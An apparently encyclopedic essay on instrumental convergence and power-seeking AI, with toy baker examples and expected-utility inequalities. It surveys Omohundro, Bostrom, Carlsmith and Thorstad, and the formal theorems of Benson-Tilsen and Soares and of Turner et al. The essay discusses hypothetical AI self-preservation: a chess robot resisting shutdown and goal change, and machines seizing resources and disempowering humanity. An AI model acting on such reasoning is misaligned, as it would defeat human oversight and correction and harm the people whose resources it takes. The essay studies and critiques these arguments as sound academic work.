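# Instrumental convergence, and whether agents that leave their constraints seek control over resources

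## The idea that different goals call for the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as survival, money, energy and computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its present name in 2012. It matters mostly in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If the thesis holds, people can predict some of what a powerful machine would try to get without knowing its ultimate goal, and much of it would be things that people need too.

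### Agents, goals and constraints

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. People are agents, and so are some computer programs. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. A baker whose final goal is for the town to eat her bread might have flour, a lease, a night's sleep, savings, good health and a reliable van as instrumental goals. Her brother, whose final goal is to see every species of owl in Europe, has no use for the flour or the lease, but he also wants savings, good health and a reliable van.

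Most of the arguments assume an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the baker values each loaf sold at one point. A market stall would certainly sell 100 loaves a day. A shop would sell either 300 or 40, with equal probability, which averages 170, so she chooses the shop. She doesn't have to do this calculation to count as maximising expected utility, as long as she chooses as if she had.

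A constraint is a limit on what an agent can do, on what it can do without penalty, or on what its own goals permit. The baker faces all three kinds. Her oven holds sixty loaves, the town fines anyone who sells bread on a Sunday, and she would not put sawdust in the flour even if nobody could find out, because she does not want to cheat people.

### From a mathematics problem to a general argument

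The idea circulated as a story before anyone set it out as an argument. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky, describes a larger version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The goal isn't sinister in either version, but the machine takes the resources because more computers would help it solve the problem and it has no reason to hold back.

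In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude did not take over the planet to finish the proof, but this is weak evidence about Minsky's machine, because his story requires a system that cares only about the proof and needs more computers than it already has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known defenders of the thesis, took the proof as a warning about AI's abilities. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as expecting the same methods to "make AI better at making AI".

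A more famous example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote about in 2003. With enough power, it would turn everything in reach, including people, into paperclips or machinery for making them. Its goal is different from that of the machine seeking a proof, but both could use the whole Earth to pursue their goals.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed in 2008) turned this sort of story into a claim about sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. His running example was a chess robot. In a March 2008 conference talk (transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*), he said that a robot that is switched off plays no more chess, which is a terrible outcome by its own standard, so it would act to prevent it. He said it would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, and would in general behave like "a human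 sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro uses economics to explain why a chess robot would reason like this. Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, rather in New York than Chicago, and rather in Chicago than Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel, and never end up anywhere it likes better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that is not open to this kind of loss must act as if it maximised expected utility. A machine that can rewrite itself would look for such inconsistencies and fix them, provided the repair doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less sure of this step. An agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves some effort, so the pressure towards consistent preferences may be weak.

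The word "drive" has caused some confusion. Omohundro uses it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which involves no feeling or urge. Bostrom points out that nearly everyone has reason to file a tax return, because failing to file causes trouble that interferes with their other goals, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to fill in tax forms. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a similar example. The passengers on an aeroplane all bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be silly to conclude that they enjoy buying tickets. In practice, an agent drops an instrumental goal as soon as it stops helping, whereas someone with an urge to buy tickets would buy them even if they led nowhere. A good chess program, for example, defends its pawns until giving one away wins the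 game.

Most later writers quote Bostrom's own formulation, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls means convergent if having them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that such means "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Not everyone accepts this inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad treats this formulation as a leading statement of the thesis and challenges the arguments for AI power-seeking that appeal to it.

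### The usual list

Bostrom names five convergent means. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, groups much the same means under four headings, including a separate one for efficiency.

Survival comes first on Bostrom's list. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, even if it places no value on survival itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot on its way to fetch the coffee, which "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the reasoning easily and explains it to friends, while some adults in his audiences have stood up, red in the face, to object.

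For software, though, survival need not mean the survival of any one copy. A program that can duplicate itself may have little reason to protect a particular machine, and Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals is in a sense more basic than surviving. An agent will do more for its present goals in the future if it still has them then. If the baker took a pill that made her indifferent to bread, the town would get less bread, which is a loss judged by what she wants today. Omohundro's chess robot resists an owner who would like it to enjoy checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

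Both writers list exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment to add a marketer's goals to its own. An agent that nobody trusts might make keeping promises one of its final goals, and let others inspect the change, so that they will do business with it.

The third item is self-improvement. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions about almost anything, and Omohundro adds that an efficiency gain takes resources to achieve only once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs. But thinking also uses resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to do much of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

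The fourth, better technology, lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, as an oven does for the baker and binoculars do for her brother. Which technology counts as better depends on the agent's goals. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms made their skill worthless.

The last of these shared means is acquiring resources. Every physical action and every computation uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. The chess robot can use computing power for its search and money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro concludes that it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. An agent with a small goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use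 extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is less useful than the one before, but the agent will keep checking if doing so has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do.

That proviso matters a great deal, because Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He assumes it has no serious rivals and has technology that makes gathering more matter extremely easy. He says that agents without such technology may often find further resources not worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents whose competitors got to the resources first. The baker is in that position, since past a certain point another loan is more trouble than it is worth to her.

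### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Somebody could accept everything so far and still not worry, because a machine clever enough to take over the world's resources might also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. Mark Waser argued something similar in 2008, claiming that ethics is a state towards which intelligent behaviour tends.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures the two as axes on a graph "along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A cleverer baker would find better ways to sell bread, but her cleverness would not by itself give her a different goal, such as watching owls or doing good.

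Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection from moral philosophy is that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them to act on them. Bostrom replies that an agent could still be superb at planning while lacking the faculty needed to grasp such facts. Critics might say that this agent is not fully "rational". He is willing to concede the term, since an agent can fall short of their standard and still be very powerful.

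The argument for danger needs both the orthogonality and convergence theses. Orthogonality allows for a superintelligence that only wants to count grains of sand, which sounds fairly harmless until convergence adds that such a machine would want resources. Wanting resources would not be a danger if great intelligence always brought good values, since the resources would then go to good ends. If both theses hold, a machine with a goal as innocent as calculating the digits of pi may have a reason to take what people need to live. However, orthogonality only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't establish which goals developers are likely to end up giving their machines, and Bostrom says explicitly that building in a chosen goal might be hard in practice.

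### The case as its defenders put it

Arbital has the most careful statement of what a defender of this idea has to show. A strategy is convergent if it is part of the best available plan for at least 90 per cent of a very large collection of goals, each simple enough to write as a short computer program. The 90 per cent cut-off is arbitrary. Nobody has run this test, which is meant to make an intuition more precise. Other researchers have since tried to prove related theorems.

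For resources, the intuition is easy to spell out. Write $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ for the expected utility of a plan $\pi$. An agent has a use for every last joule of energy if, for each plan $\pi_i$, there is another plan $\pi_j$ that uses one more joule and does better:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_j] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i]$$

Making paperclips and making diamonds both fit this condition. Keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible also fits, though less obviously, because an agent with more energy can build a stronger fortress around the button and keep it in repair for longer. Even a benevolent machine that wanted a flourishing civilisation could use more energy to make that civilisation slightly larger or longer-lived.

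An agent with a limited task and a penalty in its goals for side effects would be an exception. Arbital accepts this, and describes convergence as a default that engineers could deliberately avert. Defenders reply that averting it takes work, and that the default returns if the work fails. This seems right, but the default comes from counting goals in an imagined collection, which doesn't show how closely the goals of an actual trained system resemble a draw from that collection.

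Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to close this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that current methods of developing AI can leave a superintelligence with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can't predict or shape very well. Its instrumental goals are easier to guess, just as we can guess that nearly all drivers will stop for fuel without knowing where they are going.

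They then consider what such a machine would prefer. It would like to survive, even without a survival instinct, since its goals will probably go unmet if it doesn't. It would like more powerful computers and better technology. It would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. It would also like people not to build a second superintelligence, which might force it to share. To prevent that, it would have to act before they built one, and it doesn't control when that would be. None of these preferences requires the machine to hate people. In their account the danger is indifference, because the machine cares about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and happy, free human beings are not the best way to get any of them.

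They stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", and accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. Their case is strongest for the agent they describe, which is far more capable than humans and has at least some preferences that no amount of resources would satisfy. The case weakens as the agent becomes less capable or its preferences become easier to satisfy, and most systems observed so far have been much less capable than the agent they describe.

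### The escape claim

Instrumental convergence does not directly imply that an agent that gets past a constraint will then tend to seek control over resources. That is a separate claim, which can be called the escape claim.

Suppose the baker's landlord locks the kitchen at ten every night, and she gets hold of a key. She already had reasons to want money and a second oven. The escape claim is a prediction about what she does once she has the key. She might empty the landlord's till, or she might bake until midnight and go home. To predict which, we would need to know how much she values the money in the till, what she might lose by taking it, and whether anything besides the lock had kept her from taking it before.

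The classic texts come close to claiming that agents that escape their constraints will seek control over resources, but they don't quite say so. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro warned against relying on barriers to stop a machine from improving itself. If the improvement serves its goals, the machine "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". That is a reason to expect the machine to get past the barriers, but it leaves open what the machine would do afterwards. Bostrom comes closer. His pi-calculating machine may behave well for as long as good behaviour gets it more digits, but in a new situation where it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its conduct "would instantly take a sinister turn". Getting past a constraint could put an agent in a situation like that, or it could just let the agent finish the job it was doing.

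## From what would help an agent to what it will do

The money in the landlord's till would help the baker, but that doesn't mean she will take it. Bostrom defines convergent means in a single sentence that goes from what would help an agent to what it is likely to do. In the abstract of the same paper, he states the thesis as a claim about behaviour, writing that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals".

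### Three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of that sentence and adds a third claim, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, the three are:

1. The usefulness claim: power would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
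3. The takeover claim: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad calls these claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He points out that several recent papers define instrumental convergence as the usefulness claim alone, and then assume or argue that the pursuit claim follows. He also thinks the takeover claim is much stronger than the pursuit claim. Most people pursue a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks their poor chances are only part of the reason, since most people would find ruling the world rather unappealing.

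The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes much the same distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it and would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing. It would be irrational for an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and develop advanced technology on the way, because that would delay the milk.

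Gallow thinks people often obscure the gap between what would help an agent and what it will do when they say that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to get resources. This could mean that it would benefit from having them or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. The first reading is easier to defend, but only the second supports a prediction about the machine's behaviour.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the baker rates an ordinary night's baking at 100 points, the same night with the till's contents in her pocket at 140, and a night at the police station at 0. The money is plainly useful to her. Write $p$ for her chance of getting away with it, $S$ for the value of success, $F$ for the value of failure and $N$ for the value of the best thing she could do instead. Going for the till is rational only if

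$$pS + (1-p)F > N$$

With even odds of success, theft yields 70 on average, so she bakes. Theft would yield more than baking only if its chance of success were above about 71 per cent.

Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he were certain to get away with it. He has plenty of uses for money, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Similarly, if the baker's objection to stealing takes 50 points off the value of a successful theft, success is worth only 90 to her, and she won't steal from the till however good her odds are.

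The agent in this example can still be maximising expected utility, because his scruples are part of what he wants. But we can't conclude that he will take the money just because it would help him, unless we know what else he cares about. A defender could reply that the paperclip machine cares only about paperclips. That is true of the machine in the story, but Thorstad objects that someone has to show that real AI systems would be like it, or would at least care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower all of them to achieve their goals.

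### Where an argument for catastrophe uses them

Carlsmith (2021) gives a complete argument for danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which makes it possible to see what each claim contributes. The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column gives the form of instrumental convergence that each premise needs, largely following Thorstad.

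| | Premise | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will become possible and affordable to build such systems. | Nothing |
| 2 | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Nothing |
| 3 | It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | The pursuit claim |
| 4 | Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | The pursuit claim, for large amounts of power |
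| 5 | Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | The takeover claim |
| 6 | That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | The takeover claim, and a judgement about what makes a future good |

Carlsmith put rough odds on each of the six premises and estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that all of them were true. By May 2022 he had raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

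Thorstad may ask for slightly more than the argument needs. His takeover claim concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", each of which seeks enough power to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise concerns only some deployed systems, and his fifth concerns the total power they gain. A thousand systems could each take a modest amount and together leave people with very little, without any of them aiming to do so. However, the premise about difficulty does require that a wide range of goals lead to power-seeking, because if only a few odd goals did, engineers could avoid them.

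Carlsmith also has a version of instrumental convergence that starts from a misaligned system, one whose flawed goals lead it to do things its designers did not intend. His example is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. This is harmful but does not threaten the future. The system would be much more dangerous if it broke into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when people tried to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith hypothesizes that a capable planner whose flawed goals cause unintended behavior will, by default, also try to gain or keep control like this in at least some physically possible circumstances.

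Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. The grid system might plan cleverly for town A without ever considering seizing anything, perhaps because its training had rewarded habits of thought that avoid such plans. He calls this "a delicate dance" because the system would have to keep passing over an option that, by its own picture of the world, would get it more of what it wants.

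As early evidence, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any reward for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the barricade, the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it in their room. The agents did pursue what was useful to them, but they had no competing goals, and their trainers did nothing to discourage them from taking things. Gallow and Thorstad would also expect agents to take the ramp under those conditions.

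Assuming that an agent is misaligned doesn't remove Thorstad's worry, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad suggests two forms of misalignment that would be bad enough to be dangerous. The agent might give far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment, or it might value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. He thinks known training failures fall well short of either.

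### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin attacks the usefulness claim as it applies to very large amounts of resources. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, you have an instrumental reason to open your umbrella if you want to stay dry and the umbrella isn't full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if acquiring extreme levels of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have. Sharadin admits that this seems obvious, since an agent can always sell spare energy and buy whatever it needs. But people might ban a technology or build a bunker because of the conclusion, so Sharadin wants an account of what "promote" means.

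The natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely. The trouble is to say more likely than what. If $G$ is the goal and $\varphi$ the action, the account has the form

$$\Pr(G \mid \varphi) > B$$

and somebody has to supply the baseline $B$. Sharadin tries three baselines on an academic called Artie, and all of them go wrong.

If $B$ is the chance of success when Artie does nothing, the account implies that doing nothing can't promote his goal, because its chance of success can't be higher than $B$. But doing nothing is sometimes the only way to succeed, as when he has applied for a job that he will get as long as he doesn't pester anyone about it.

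Perhaps $B$ is his chance of success if he doesn't do the act in question. Suppose emailing either the head of department or the dean would get him the job, and he would email the dean if he didn't email the head. Emailing the head then makes no difference to his chances, so it doesn't count as promoting anything, even though it guarantees him the job.

The last candidate is his chance of success just before he acts. Artie now wants tenure. He is 88 per cent likely to decide to publish regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure. There is a 10 per cent likelihood that he will publish sporadically, with a 75 per cent chance of tenure, and a 2 per cent likelihood that he will publish nothing, with a chance of 0.1 per cent. His overall chance beforehand is

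$$0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.02 \times 0.001 \approx 0.911$$

If he decides to publish sporadically, his chance of tenure falls to 0.75, so the account implies that he is working against his own tenure. That is absurd, because publishing sporadically helps his chances far more than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's remedy is to compare actions with each other. Doing $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$ promotes a goal if

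$$\Pr(G \mid \varphi) > \Pr(G \mid \psi)$$

This handles all of Artie's cases, but it also makes Bostrom's conclusion much less alarming. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but this matters only if he is likely to face that choice. Likewise, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources rather than none at all, which is harmless unless those are the only options. Sharadin remarks that we could prevent such a choice by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme levels rather than moderate ones would be worrying, but Sharadin thinks many goals don't give an agent one. A million dollars is no better than one dollar if you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, and it is worse if you want to be middle class.

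The gum example is slightly weaker than it looks. A million dollars might make success very slightly more certain, in case the price of gum has gone up, just as endless checks might for Bostrom's 32 paperclips. If getting the extra money has no drawbacks and the agent has nothing better to do, that tiny improvement is reason enough to get it. So the disagreement is again about the drawbacks of pursuing resources, and Sharadin has a better argument about those. Having more resources may help with an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of pi, but trying to get extreme amounts is harder than trying to get moderate amounts, and can fail in worse ways. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Gallow makes the same point, and it applies even to the goals that best support Bostrom's argument.

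Another account of promotion, the fit-based account, doesn't use probability. It holds that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the way the goal represents it. An agent can therefore promote a goal that nobody can fully achieve, such as the goal of achieving nothing, by getting closer to it. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world where it has counted 99 per cent of them fits the goal better than one where it has counted half. Owning a thousand power stations doesn't improve the fit if the agent has counted no more sand. Sharadin concludes that on this account resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves having them.

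This argument seems to rule out too much. The baker's goal is for the town to eat her bread, and the town has eaten no more of it once she has a sack of flour in her kitchen. If buying power stations doesn't promote counting sand, it is hard to see how buying flour promotes feeding the town, yet flour is clearly a useful means to that goal. Sharadin notes that supporters of the fit-based account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of what to compare with what.

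Defenders of instrumental convergence can avoid some of this by dropping the word "promote". An agent that maximises expected utility already compares each option with the others, so the baseline problem doesn't arise. Gallow frames the question this way, as does the philosopher Tarsney (2025) in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Defenders still have to describe the agent's other options, and an argument that includes only "take everything" and "take nothing" omits most of them.

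### Useful almost by definition

Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. If an agent prefers some outcomes to others, having more options makes it more likely, other things equal, that it can achieve one of the better ones.

Gallow agrees that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, and thinks that is the problem with them. Suppose power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. Then power is useful, but so is a free supply of birthday candles, and we don't conclude from this that superintelligent machines will collect candles. On this definition, we also can't know what power would look like for an agent until we know its ends, and we have no reason to assume that people must lose whatever power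 the agent gains.

If power means having more options, its usefulness is no longer guaranteed. More options take longer to consider, and neighbours may resent an agent that has far more options than they do and start to compete with it. Gallow thinks it can be rational to prefer a short list of options chosen by someone else. He does show that random desires produce a slight bias towards keeping choices open, but he distinguishes this from a bias towards power in any ordinary sense.

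Carlsmith's answer supports the usefulness claim well enough, at least for agents with goals that power could advance with little downside. It doesn't establish the pursuit claim, as he later acknowledged. In a February 2025 essay, he wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now argues that what matters is whether seeking power is an AI's best option overall, not just whether some part of its motivation gives it some incentive to do so.

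He illustrates this with an employee who is tempted to hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money under those conditions, minds lying and stealing, and dreads failure. These are the quantities in the baker's inequality, with her dislike of lying and stealing subtracted from the value of success.

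### Whether the costs fall as ability rises

The most serious reply to Gallow is that his billionaire example depends on how hard it is for him to make a billion dollars. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith notes that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the returns are too low for the effort, but most would "walk across the street to pick up a billion dollar check". People readily seek power when it is easy to get. A superintelligence might find nearly everything easy, and it would then do what would help it.

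Carlsmith's later essay considers an AI that could take over the world extremely easily and in many different ways. It has little reason to fear failure, because it will almost certainly succeed. Its scruples also matter less, because it probably doesn't object to at least one of the many routes. Its choice then depends on whether it would get more of what it wants after a takeover than from its best alternative. In the inequality, $p$ is close to 1 and the condition reduces to $S > N$. Even a slight benefit from ruling the world would then be enough, so the argument needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks the step from "this would be useful" to "it will do this" is much harder to defend for an AI that can't take over so easily, and that the classic writing on AI risk has tended to neglect this step.

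Gallow had heard the falling-costs argument in conversation, and he replies that "a cost is something you don't want". Assuming that power would cost a superintelligence little therefore means assuming something about its desires, which anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis has agreed not to do by a priori reasoning alone. Seizing a power station could be costly even for a machine able to do it in an afternoon, because the machine might have a strong aversion to power stations.

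This works against some deterrents better than others. How much an agent minds lying or hurting people depends on what it wants, and greater ability need not change that. But greater ability should reduce the chance of failure, and so raise $p$, for agents with all sorts of goals, as Carlsmith's argument requires. It can also raise $N$, because an AI able to overpower everyone might be able to get most of what it wants by working for them. If the agent objects to ruling people at all, having many routes to power won't remove that objection.

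Tarsney's account of near-absolute power supports the falling-costs argument, but only in the extreme case where an agent could gain such power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position, because it can choose its favourite outcome, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that nearly absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they already had very good prospects without it or stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how an AI would behave in a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking it is risky.

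Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over by itself if AI abilities rose very fast. He also thinks this is far from obvious, because many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could have used them for security and for monitoring their successor. He is less hopeful about avoiding a world where people's safety depends partly on AI systems choosing not to cooperate in seeking power.

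Tarsney also replies to Gallow about unknown desires. An AI might be averse to seeking power for its own sake, just as Thorstad is averse to robbing banks. But if we know nothing about what the AI wants, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities would roughly cancel out, and the usefulness of power could still lead the AI to seek it. This reply works only while we are ignorant of the AI's desires, and developers who train their systems not to grab power have some reason to expect aversion. Tarsney leaves open the calculation he finds most interesting, which is how likely an agent would be to seek power when it had only a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. That calculation would require well-founded assumptions about how likely the agent is to have each possible set of desires.

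## Theorems about agents that maximise reward

The calculation that Tarsney leaves open requires a list of the agent's possible actions and goals. Informal arguments tend to leave both vague. Some researchers have specified them for small, invented worlds and proved which actions are best for which goals. Anyone can check what such a proof depends on, which is hard to do with an informal argument like the paperclip thought experiment. But the proofs cover only the invented worlds, so applying them to the real world requires a further argument that it is similar in the ways that matter.

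### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, wanted to answer people who think that a superintelligent machine would simply leave humanity alone. Their model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions use up resources or produce new ones. The regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources, which it can spend anywhere. Anything that makes further actions possible counts as a resource, so machinery and know-how count as well as energy. When the agent halts, each region gets a score for its final condition, and the agent's utility is the total:

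$$U = U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n$$

The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the region's score. People worry about the case where humans live in that region.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually generate more than that. The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. If one of the agent's best plans leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there, then at least one best plan includes an action that produces resources from that region. This is a weak result, because the agent may have other, equally good plans that don't take those resources.

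The other two theorems concern what the agent must do. Let $u$ be the best score it can get elsewhere without drawing on the region, and let $b$ be a score it could get elsewhere with the proceeds of a cheap lunch. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the region's own condition can matter to the agent, which is zero if it is indifferent. Every best plan draws on the region if

$$b > u + \Delta$$

Suppose the baker has enough fuel for 100 loaves, and firewood from the woods behind her shop would let her bake 130. Cutting it doesn't permanently use up any of her resources, since she still has her axe afterwards. If she is indifferent to the woods, all her best plans involve cutting some firewood there. They still do if the difference between the woods in their best and worst states is worth 20 loaves to her, because 130 is more than 100 plus 20. If the difference is worth 50 loaves, the theorem doesn't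 settle what she will do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics isn't difficult, and that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. They illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may care about some regions more than others. Suppose people live in a region of four bits that the agent doesn't care about, and the agent's favourite region holds four 0s. Its best plan is to burn all four of the people's bits and use the energy to turn its own 0s into 1s.

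Caring about the people's region changes what the agent does there, but the agent still burns nearly every bit or sets it to 1, and the residents may have preferred to keep some bits at 0. Thorstad objects that designers choose how much weight the region gets and could easily make it large, in which case the agent would bring resources in from elsewhere. That would stop the agent from burning the residents' bits for use in other places, but the result would be good for the residents only if the agent's idea of a good region were close to theirs.

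The model also implies that a machine would have reason to take the energy on Earth even though there is more in space, contrary to the suggestion that it would go and live there. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds around a hundred million more. The machine would leave this energy only if collecting it used more resources than it provided. Similarly, the agent in the model trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

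These conclusions rest on several assumptions:

- The agent knows exactly what every action will do, and it always finds the best plan.
- It stands outside the world, so nothing in a region can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule.
- Extra resources never make it worse off. They only add to the actions it can take.
- Only the final condition of the world counts, and the regions' scores simply add up.
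- Other agents are predictable parts of a region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system could meet the first assumption, but argue that if a perfect planner would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful imperfect one probably would too, provided it could work out how. Neyer (2022) challenges the second assumption in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*. Neyer, a self-described amateur in the field who has worked on data-centre reliability at Google, points out that an AI's hardware breaks down, so the AI needs people to replace the parts, factories to make them and trade routes to deliver them. It may not understand all of these very well, so looking after the people around it might be its safest plan. The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that this is a good argument against an AI suddenly killing everyone, but not against it gradually replacing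 everyone through automation. That seems right, since the dependence protects people only while the AI needs them.

### Markov decision processes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares build resources into the world in which their agents act. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) leave resources out and ask whether agents still tend to seek power.

The theorems use the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as everything on the screen in Pac-Man. In each state the agent chooses an action, and a fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy specifies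 what the agent does in each state.

The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. If $R$ is the reward function and the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, its total is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

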